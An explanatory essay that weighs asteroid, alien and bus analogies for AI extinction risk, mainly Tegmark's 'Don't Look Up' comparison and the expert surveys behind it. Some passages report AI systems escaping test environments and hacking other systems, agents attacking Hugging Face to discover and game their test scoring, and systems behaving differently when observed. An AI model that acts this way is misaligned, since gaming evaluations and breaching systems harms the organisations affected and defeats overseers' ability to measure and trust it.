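# Asteroids, aliens and other hypothetical catastrophes as analogies for AI risk

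## What are these analogies, and how do they work as arguments?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to a large asteroid heading for Earth, one that half of astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, had earlier compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilization that expects to arrive in a few decades.

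Both analogies compare AI to a hypothetical catastrophe, meaning one that has not happened to humanity. People who warn about AI use such comparisons to argue that society should prepare now, or to convey how large and strange they think the danger is. Skeptics make comparisons too. The best known came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who likened worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

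### Terms

Every analogy has a source, the familiar case, and a target, the case the speaker wants to explain or judge. When TIME asked Tegmark which book or film best represents the likely future of AI, he chose the satire *Don't Look Up*, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". Here the asteroid is the source and superintelligence the target.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The comparisons with asteroids and aliens concern this kind of AI, but politicians have lately used the word more loosely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, objects to President Trump's use of it as a general name for AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Джефри Хинтън*, a Bulgarian report on Hinton's interview with the Guardian.

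An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In much of the AI debate, people use the term to mean only extinction.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious or conscious. Tegmark's example is the West African black rhino, which humans wiped out because they had other plans for its horns and habitat, not because they hated rhinos. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel described real systems similarly in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. He told CNN that the models were amoral rather than evil and were "just trying to complete their goals" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

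Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, and loss of privacy and work. The line between present harms and existential risk is not always clear. Those hacking incidents have already hurt organizations, so they count as present harms, but Hinton and others cite them mainly as early signs of something worse.

### Three uses of a comparison

Sometimes a comparison only illustrates a point that the speaker argues for separately. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. The aliens in the scene are harmless, and Amodei would like their advice. His reasons for thinking AI risky don't depend on the scene.

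A comparison can also make a threat vivid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told ABC News that building superintelligence is fairly compared to summoning an alien species whose mind people do not fully understand, and that he found this frightening, as reported in Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»: Ушедший из Anthropic учёный сравнил супер-ИИ с разумом пришельца*. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a record of a conference interview, Hinton says that humanity has a cuddly tiger cub and had better worry about what happens when it grows up. Anyone who already expects AI to become powerful and hard to control will find the image apt. It offers no new evidence to anyone who doubts this, because it takes for granted that AI will develop as a tiger cub does.

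The most ambitious use of these analogies is the consistency argument: you would act in the hypothetical case, AI risk is alike in the relevant ways, so you should act on AI risk too. This argument depends on the comparison, which is one of its premises.

Critics and defenders of the asteroid comparison often talk past each other because one sentence can serve more than one of these purposes. The objection that asteroids have no goals identifies a flaw in the comparison as an illustration of how AI might behave, but it may not weaken a consistency argument about preparation.

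### The consistency argument, premise by premise

Hinton has an everyday version. If someone told you that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he says, you would not get on it; the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026) carries the remark in its report on the same Guardian interview. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20%. Spelled out, with the bus as the source, the reasoning runs:

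1. In the source case, a certain response is right. (You should stay off the bus.)
2. The response is right because the source case has certain features. (The chance of disaster is large, and staying off costs little.)
3. The target has those features too. (The chance of disaster from AI is large, and caution costs little beside it.)
4. The target has no further feature that cancels the reason for the response.
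5. Therefore the same kind of response is right for the target. (People should hold back from building such AI until it is safer.)

Premise 1, the verdict on the source case, looks secure, but facts can overturn it. If the town is on fire and the bus is the only way out, you should board. If no rocket can reach the asteroid, a deflection mission is a waste. It also matters whether the premise is a prediction or a judgment about what is right. Hawking and his co-authors asked whether humanity "would" send the aliens a careless reply, and answered that it probably would not. In *Don't Look Up*, a society ignores an approaching comet. If real people would behave that way, the prediction is false, but the judgment that they ought to act still holds, and the argument needs only that judgment.

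Premise 2 gives the reason for the verdict, so it fails if people have a different reason. Suppose you stay off the bus because a mechanic has found a worn brake line. You are then responding to evidence about this particular bus, and a 10% estimate with no evidence behind it might not keep you off. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, raises this problem with Hinton's figure. According to Ajker Patrika, he objects that it rests on neither science nor research and does not become scientific because a scientist states it. Hinton partly agrees. He told Digital Watch's interviewer that such numbers are "all just gut feelings", and Keen On America's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating Alien Beings* reports him saying of the 10 to 20% that nobody has a clue, except that the chance is more than 1% and less than 99%. He replies to Huang that the number conveys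 a serious danger and is not a forecast.

That reply is reasonable, but it changes the bus example. The passenger now faces a bus that might crash, but nobody can state the odds and the mechanics disagree about whether anything is wrong. Many careful people would still refuse to board, while others would first want to hear more from the mechanics. Consistency arguments about AI generally face this difficulty. When the verdict in the source case is obvious, it tends to be because the odds are clear, which they are not for AI. The more closely the source case matches the real uncertainty, the less obvious its verdict becomes.

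Premise 3 is a claim about AI, so only facts about AI can support or defeat it. A reliable method of alignment would defeat it, as would good evidence that superintelligence is impossible or that people could always switch such a system off. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, disputes this premise when he tells Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes a lab and kills millions. Analogies with asteroids, aliens or buses cannot settle whether he is right. The subtitle of Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) makes the underlying point that being able to imagine a terrible event does not mean it will happen.

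Premise 4 fails if AI differs from the source in a way that outweighs the likeness. The most obvious such difference is in benefits. Tegmark himself thinks an aligned superintelligence might solve disease and poverty, whereas a passenger who skips a bus can usually reach the same destination on the next one. Control also differs, because a passenger decides alone whether to ride, but no single person, company or country can ensure that nobody builds superintelligence. Some differences strengthen the case for caution. Fakti.bg reports Hinton as saying that there will be no second chance if AI takes control, whereas a bus service can try again after a failure.

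How much these doubts matter depends on the response the argument recommends. Hawking and his co-authors complained in 2014 that little serious research went into the risks. A call for more research can be justified despite considerable doubt about the likeness, since research is cheap. Halting development would cost far more, so a call to do that needs all four premises to be well supported.

### Which similarities matter

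Suppose Ana refuses to lend her car to her brother because he has been drinking. An hour later a friend who has also been drinking asks to drive it. To be consistent, Ana must refuse him too. Both men are also wearing green coats, but that similarity is irrelevant. Now suppose the friend only wants to sleep on the back seat. He has drunk just as much, but Ana's reason for refusing was the danger of drunk driving, so it no longer applies. A similarity matters when it is part of the reason for the original verdict, and a difference matters when it removes or outweighs that reason.

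Some differences between an asteroid and AI matter more than others, depending on the conclusion. An asteroid is made of rock and comes from space, which hardly affects the analogy. It also has no goals. That difference matters little for the conclusion that we should prepare, since a mindless object can kill everyone. It is a serious problem for the conclusion that preparation will work the way deflection works, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might react to attempts to stop it.

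Two writers can even choose the same source for opposite features. Tegmark gives his asteroid a probability. *L'intelligenza artificiale fa paura (a volte) anche a chi la costruisce*, in the Italian newspaper Domani, likens AI to a potentially destructive asteroid because the odds are hard to estimate, and contrasts AI with climate change and nuclear war, which it treats as well quantified. A reader who hears only that "AI is like an asteroid" cannot tell which claim is being made.

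### Why the disasters are hypothetical

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the scale under discussion, and human extinction could never have a precedent, because nobody would survive to cite it. The nearest events so far are much smaller. In 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report, Hinton compares the hacking incidents of summer 2026 to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979. He expects an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, such as a worldwide blackout or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He adds that people would recover from it, so even this disaster would fall far short of extinction.

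Some people use historical events instead of hypothetical ones. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares the arrival of misaligned superintelligence to the European colonization of the Americas, according to The New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says*. Unlike an imagined catastrophe, a historical event has a known outcome. But both sides in the colonization were human, so the analogy doesn't show how superintelligence would differ from any human rival, which is part of what needs explaining.

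Tegmark also gives a psychological reason, which is that people find it hard to fear what they have never experienced. A vivid analogy would make up for the missing experience. James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, takes nearly the opposite view. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz, and he counts AI among the new ones. If he is right, the public needs the asteroid analogy less than Tegmark supposes.

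Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, traces learned people's worries about cosmic disaster from Seneca's writing on comets to the question, left open by Newton's *Principia*, of whether the solar system is stable. Those thinkers worried about actual cosmic disasters, whereas Tegmark uses a hypothetical asteroid as an analogy for AI risk. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero.

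### Alarming and deflating comparisons

Alarming analogies compare AI to a case where action is plainly right, while deflating ones compare it to a case where worry is plainly silly, premature or misplaced. Ng's Mars remark has the same structure as Hinton's bus analogy but the opposite conclusion: you would not worry about overcrowding on Mars, AI is alike in the relevant ways, so you need not worry about AI. It needs the same kinds of premises and is open to the same objections. Anyone who uses it has to show that superintelligence is as remote as overcrowding on Mars, and that nothing useful can be done about it in advance.

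Other comparisons play down the risk by treating AI as a different kind of thing. On a panel with Hinton in August 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized "doomerism" and, as Egan reports, called AI a tool, double-edged like every tool. Hinton talks of alien beings. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of comparison, since aliens might form plans and tools do not. Broad and Metz cite anthrax, which states have long been able to make into a weapon of mass killing but have not used for fear of retaliation. That precedent is reassuring about governments, but it applies to AI only if the system, or whoever directs it, also has something to lose.

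Refuting an analogy for or against AI risk proves less than people tend to hope, because AI may still be dangerous if it is unlike an asteroid, and may still be safe if it is unlike overpopulation on Mars.

### Chronology

- **May 2014:** The Independent publishes the op-ed by Hawking and colleagues, with its message from an alien civilization.
- **By 2016:** Ng makes the remark about overpopulation on Mars, which Tegmark dates to that year.
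- **Late 2021:** *Don't Look Up*, a satire about the response to climate change, comes out and becomes one of Netflix's most-watched films.
- **April 2023:** TIME publishes Tegmark's article, which applies the film to AI.
- **2023:** Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and a backlash follows, including the letter *Existential Risk?*, which calls for a conversation about "the realistic risks".
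- **2025:** Hinton says people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope, as Keen On America reports.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon writes on X that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; Fortune (2026) counts over 150 million views within days.
- **Mid-September 2026:** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX call for a slowdown, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, answers that such talk is a convenient way to avoid present harms.

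## Is advanced AI like an asteroid on course for Earth?

Tegmark imagines an asteroid that half of astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. People have long thought about such impacts, at scientific conferences and in Hollywood films, so you might expect them to start on a deflection mission at once. Tegmark then replaces the asteroid with AI. Half of AI researchers, he writes, give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and people have long thought about that danger too, so you might expect an equally serious effort to steer AI away from uncontrolled superintelligence. In the spring of 2023, he instead saw "denial, mockery, and resignation".

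This is an unusually neat consistency argument because it uses the same number, 10%, for both risks. It works only if AI researchers really hold the opinion he reports and their 10% estimate should be taken as seriously as one from astronomers.

### The evasions

Most of the article lists thirteen responses to AI risk, each reworded as something a person might say about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the view that machines can never match human intelligence. Tegmark calls this view carbon chauvinism. He argues that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon atoms in a brain or silicon atoms in a computer do it. "It won't hit us for a long time" stands for Ng's position, which he expressed in his remark about Mars. Tegmark answers that forecasts have shortened, citing Hinton, who used to think general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years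 off but had just told CBS that it might be 20 years or less.

Under "The asteroid will stop before hitting us", Tegmark turns to people who accept that AI will reach human level but talk as if progress would then halt. He cites an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Under "The asteroid will almost stop", Tegmark answers those who doubt that language models could improve themselves so fast by saying that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. He says better designs must exist, since Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, while running on 12 watts and learning from far less data.

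Other headings concern what people do about the danger. Under "We've already taken all necessary precautions", Tegmark lists four things that cautious people would once have advised against and that the industry had done: teaching a powerful AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programmers build on it, and starting an arms race. In "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", he criticizes those who oppose preventive efforts because superintelligence could bring great wealth. With "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", he mocks the fear of losing to China in what he considers a suicide race that only the AI would win. He blames the silence about superintelligence on companies afraid of regulation and researchers afraid for their funding. Under another heading, he answers the complaint that such talk distracts from more pressing problems. The last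 heading is "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it".

Some of these headings make a position look sillier than it is. Only a fool would expect an asteroid to stop in mid-flight, but AI progress can slow down or level off, and a person who expects that may be wrong without being foolish. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Tegmark cites for his 10%, only partly supports him here. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty years. Tegmark preferred a prediction site where the expected gap was less than a year.

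### A film about the climate

In *Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's satire of the response to climate change, two astronomers discover a comet and calculate that it will hit Earth in about six months. (Tegmark and most others who use the film as an analogy call it an asteroid.) The astronomers tell the president that the probability of impact is 99.78%, and she suggests calling it 70%. Television hosts want a lighter story. A deflection mission launches, but the president calls it back after a technology billionaire finds valuable minerals in the comet. He proposes to break it up and mine it, but his machines fail and the comet hits Earth.

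Tegmark thinks the film is an even better parody of the response to AI than of the response to climate change. The mining plot does fit AI, because people who stand to profit from the object persuade the government to let it come. The probability fits badly. The joke works because McKay's scientists are close to certain and nobody competent disagrees with them, which makes a president who shrugs off 99.78% ridiculous. Half of AI experts say the risk is at least 10% and a quarter say it is zero, so a president who heard their estimates would have a real decision to make.

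Harrison Dupré raised a similar doubt in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"* when the article came out. She pointed out that many experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, was a long way off or would never arrive. She did not find Tegmark's answer to them very convincing. But expert opinion on the timing was already shifting. The 2022 respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2059. A year later that date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

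### Do half of AI researchers say 10%?

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them incomplete. In one question, it asked people to assume that machines would at some point be able to outdo human workers at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Among respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

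Tegmark's "half" is presumably that 48%, but he applies the figure to researchers in general rather than to the survey's respondents. He also writes of extinction, which was only an example of the "extremely bad" outcome they were asked about, and omits the assumption that somebody builds the machines.

AI Impacts asked smaller, randomly chosen groups more directly about extinction. One group of 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 162 estimated the probability that the same outcome would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. AI Impacts suggests that it was higher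 by chance, since different people answered each question, or because a specific story seems more plausible than a bare possibility.

About five-sixths of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and nobody knows what they think. They may have found the subject silly or just been busy. Even if all 738 respondents had answered the main question, 48% of them would be about 350 people, or 8% of those contacted. The extinction questions got few answers because each participant saw only a random selection of questions, not because most participants skipped them, as some critics concluded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who saw a question answered it 96% of the time on average.

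Self-selection can still have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question before the event began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Most of the audience was already worried about AI, and the researchers who ran the survey list this among the likely reasons for the gap. An email survey of conference authors has the same problem, but to a much lesser degree.

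The 2023 figure comes from a larger survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also describes checks on whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. The median answer to the direct question about extinction was again 5%, based on 1,321 responses.

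AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that the median probability given for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and that the mean was 18%, based on 1,489 answers. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. Tegmark's sentence was imprecise when he wrote it but is now nearly accurate, since about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something comparably permanent at 10% or more. However, only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, fewer than in 2022, and the answers were almost two years old when they were published.

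Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faults AI Impacts for how it frames its questions about extinction. The criticism has some merit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists large framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that they attract researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. The 2022 medians of 5% and 10% illustrate how much the wording may matter.

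In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 69% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more than it did at the time. That result doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, so if Tegmark only wanted more safety research, he could have cited it instead of comparing AI to an asteroid.

### How astronomers arrive at a probability

In late December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4. It was an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to wreck a city but far too small to threaten the human species. By the end of January 2025, NASA estimated a more than 1% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size, then dropped to a few thousandths of a percent within a week.

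Astronomers calculate the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth from telescope measurements rather than from opinions. Telescopes record where the asteroid appears in the sky at particular times, with a small error in each measurement. A computer finds the orbits that fit these measurements, giving more weight to those that fit better, and projects each one forward to the date of the possible impact under the gravity of the Sun and the planets. The candidates start out very close together, but tiny differences in how long they take to circle the Sun add up over the years. By the date of the possible impact, they are spread along a long, thin band in space. The impact probability is the weighted share of candidates that hit Earth.

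If the candidates lie evenly along the band, and the band passes through Earth, the arithmetic is simple:

probability of impact = width of Earth ÷ length of the band

Suppose the band is 100 Earth-widths long.

| Observations | Length of the band | Is Earth inside it? | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nights | 100 Earth-widths | Yes | 1% |
| Some weeks later | 33 Earth-widths | Yes | about 3% |
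| Some weeks after that | 5 Earth-widths | No | 0% |

The asteroid was on the same path all along, so it was no more dangerous in the second row than in the first. Astronomers had ruled out two-thirds of the places where it might have been, all of which would have missed Earth, so Earth took up a larger share of what remained. When they narrowed the band again, Earth fell outside it.

This also means that a rise from 1% to 3% is no reason to expect a further rise. When the odds were 1%, an astronomer could have calculated that the next observations had about a one-in-three chance of leaving Earth inside the shorter band, tripling the odds, and a two-in-three chance of reducing them to zero. One-third of 3% is 1%, so the 1% estimate already accounted for both possibilities. Of the asteroids that reach 3%, about one in 33 will hit Earth, and the odds for the other 32 will eventually fall to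 zero. Real bands are denser in some places than in others, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the principle.

Nobody launched a deflection mission when the chance of impact was 3%. Astronomers arranged more observations instead, including time on the James Webb Space Telescope. This was clearly right, because they had almost eight years and the measurement was bound to improve. The precedent is awkward for Tegmark, who expects a serious probability of impact to prompt a deflection mission. He can fairly answer that 10% is more than 3%, that extinction is worse than a ruined city, and that AI offers no equivalent of waiting for better measurements.

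### Opinion without a telescope

That answer also shows where his comparison is weak. An AI researcher's estimate of 10% does not come from dividing one measured length by another, as an asteroid's impact probability does. Researchers have no band of possible futures with a known density, and no routine observations to narrow it. Their median rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and the end of 2024, a little like the rise for 2024 YR4, but the later figure came from a different set of respondents after an eventful year in AI. An asteroid's odds normally settle near zero or near certainty well before the date of impact. Nothing guarantees that estimates for AI will do the same, and the median might keep rising or stay at 10% for decades.

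Experts also disagree far more about AI than about asteroids. In February 2025, NASA's and the European Space Agency's estimates of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, because the agencies used much the same observations and physics. AI researchers also read much the same papers, yet their answers to the extinction question in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. Hanania asks what a non-expert can do with such numbers. He writes that you can generally trust a consensus among experts, but that this field cannot agree on anything. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, since either is far too high. I think that is right about safety research and tests, which are worth paying for at 2%, but it is much less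 obvious for a halt to development.

More surveys won't fix this, because they collect more opinions and no new measurements. In the paper on language models, for example, researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the main answer was 10%. These models learned from text that people wrote, much of it about AI risk, so their agreement is closer to repetition than to a report from a second observatory. Statements by people inside the companies add knowledge of what is going on there, but the estimates still differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss.

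It is also unclear what many of the forecasters assumed. An asteroid's published odds are the chance that it hits Earth if nobody intervenes. A researcher who gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction may be counting on governments to step in, as another of Hanania's readers pointed out. In that case, the low number is not an argument against regulation, because the researcher has already assumed there will be some. The Harvard researchers tried to deal with this by adding "unimpeded" in parentheses to their question, which may be one reason their audience's answers were so high.

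Some predictions about AI can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, practised forecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions about AI, then measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. By 2040, one group's forecast will look better than the other's. A good record on such questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster on harder ones. But whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a very different question from whether AI will solve a mathematics problem, and no forecaster will ever build up a record on it.

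Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this disqualifies the predictions as science. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. An astronomer's warning is easy to test because it implies where the asteroid should appear in the sky tonight.

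An astronomer can also explain how an asteroid would kill people. In *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, the economist Acemoglu (2021) describes the object that struck Mexico at the end of the age of dinosaurs. It was about 10 kilometres across, moved at more than 60,000 kilometres an hour, and caused an explosion billions of times greater than the Hiroshima bomb. People accept that such an impact would be deadly without asking for more steps, but they dispute how AI would kill. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines it working alone in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would most likely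 fail, because biology depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and one piece out of place ruins the result.

Tegmark replies that the victims of a more intelligent species can't foresee how that species will harm them, just as the rhinos could not have predicted what would happen to them. That explains why a true warning might lack detail, but a false warning would lack it too, so the missing detail isn't evidence for either side.

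In October 2026, Domani likened AI to an asteroid because the odds are hard to estimate. I think asteroids are a poor example of this, because once astronomers have tracked one for a few months, they know its odds of hitting Earth better than anyone knows the odds of nuclear war. They also know a good deal about how many are left to find. According to Open Philanthropy, NASA reports that it has identified all near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the size that killed the dinosaurs. Domani's comparison does suit a newly discovered asteroid, and its advice to keep a possible threat in mind even when nobody can put a good number on it is still sensible.

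### Builders, benefits and strategy

Critics of the asteroid comparison also point out that companies build AI on purpose, whereas nobody builds an asteroid. The comparison hides this by making AI look like an outside threat. A defender can reply that where a danger comes from doesn't change how bad it is. If anything, the difference strengthens the case for acting, because action is easier when there is someone to regulate, sue or persuade.

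Astronomers have no financial interest in whether an asteroid hits, but many AI researchers get their salaries or grants from the industry they are judging. This weakens the analogy, because it affects how far we can trust the experts. Tegmark quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it, and he thinks this explains some of the silence about superintelligence. A skeptic could reply that the industry also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since talk of world-ending power advertises its product. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was asked about marketing in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, and encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her. These interests could bias estimates in either direction, so they don't show whether 10% is too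 high or too low, but they do make it harder to trust than a 10% estimate from astronomers.

The analogy's biggest weakness is that advanced AI could also bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody expects from an asteroid impact. The researchers in the 2022 survey gave "extremely good" outcomes a mean probability of 24%, compared with 14% for "extremely bad" ones. Tegmark's heading about the valuable asteroid makes this hope sound like the film's mining scheme. He defends the comparison by arguing that only an aligned superintelligence would bring the benefits, and that a pause would delay them without giving them up.

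The defender has a better reply, which one of Hanania's readers outlined. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and a 10% chance overall that it kills everyone. It can kill everyone only if somebody builds it, so the risk if it is built is 20%. The miracle cures also depend on building it, so anyone who argues that the benefits justify the gamble has to weigh them against a 20% risk, not 10%. The benefits still matter, because postponing cures means that more people die, whereas deflecting an asteroid a year early does little harm to anyone. I think the benefits defeat an argument for never building superintelligence, at least if someone finds a way to make it safe. But an argument for waiting remains fairly strong, provided that people use the time to reduce the danger.

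An asteroid also has no strategy and won't behave differently because a telescope is pointing at it, but AI systems may change their behaviour when they are observed. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to find out how their test was scored so that they could outwit it, according to SMARTmania's summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. If systems try to beat the tests used to judge them, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A skeptic can correctly answer that these agents wanted a good score and had no plans against humanity, but a misaligned system can do harm without such plans. This difference from an asteroid makes AI harder to measure and harder to fix late, which strengthens the case for caution but undermines any promise that the fix will work.

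### Deflecting an asteroid, stopping a project

On 26 September 2022, in its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across that circles a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about half an hour. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The test showed that the basic method of planetary defense, which means finding and deflecting asteroids and comets, works on a real target. Nobody has done anything comparable for superintelligence. Tegmark admits that he and other safety researchers have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for aligning or controlling it.

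DART helps his critics less than it first appears to. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has more than 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and no one has shown that a spacecraft could deflect one. Humanity would therefore face an asteroid big enough to cause extinction without a tested solution, as it does with AI. Even so, people would hardly conclude that they should do nothing. But the lack of a tested method affects which actions make sense. It makes it harder to promise that money spent on alignment will bring safety, as money spent on a proven deflection system might, and harder to justify waiting until the danger is close to deal with it.

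Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, so they also have the option of not building it. In one way this is easier than any space mission, because it requires no new technology. Many of the people who would have to stop seem willing to consider it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

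People disagree about whether a company can pause alone. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that "no player can pause alone," meaning that any company that tried would lose out to competitors. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Irving told Reuters that companies could stop unilaterally and that they overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem. Both can be right, because a company can stop its own work if it accepts a competitive disadvantage, but superintelligence may still arrive if a rival carries on.

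The asteroid analogy is misleading about the cooperation that AI requires. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call this a best-shot problem, because the best single effort determines the result. Restraint over AI is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines it. Countries facing an asteroid may argue over who pays for the rocket, but countries in a race for superintelligence have to trust, or check, that the others are holding back. People's ability to stop building AI strengthens the case for action, although success is less likely because everyone has to stop.

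### Fifty years' warning, and Acemoglu's asteroid

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote the 2014 op-ed with Hawking, uses an asteroid for a different purpose. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines one due to hit Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would say it was too soon to worry, or wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He is answering the claim that superintelligence is too far off to matter, and his argument requires only that a distant date is a poor reason to do nothing when the work may take a long time. It doesn't depend on half of the experts putting the risk at 10%, or on AI behaving like an asteroid.

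This modest version survives most of the objections above. Its weakness is that nobody in 2019 knew what a superintelligence would look like inside, whereas engineers can start on a deflection system decades ahead because they already know what an asteroid is and how it moves. Early work on AI might therefore have been wasted on the wrong design. Russell can reply that some problems, such as how to give a machine the right goals, arise for almost any design. Uncertainty about the date also supports his case. If a solution might take 5 to 40 years and the danger might arrive in 10 to 50, waiting for the date to become clear may leave too little time.

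Acemoglu's May 2021 column opens with an asteroid as an example of a natural existential risk, which he contrasts with the risks that humans create. He then turns to *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in 1,000 from climate change and one in 10 from unaligned AI. Although people use an asteroid to illustrate the risk from AI, Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets.

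Acemoglu is not persuaded, because he thinks superintelligence is unlikely any time soon and even less likely to destroy civilization. He also objects to what he takes to be Ord's view that reducing existential risk comes before everything else. He says this view would require us to enslave most of humanity for several centuries if that would make extinction much less likely.

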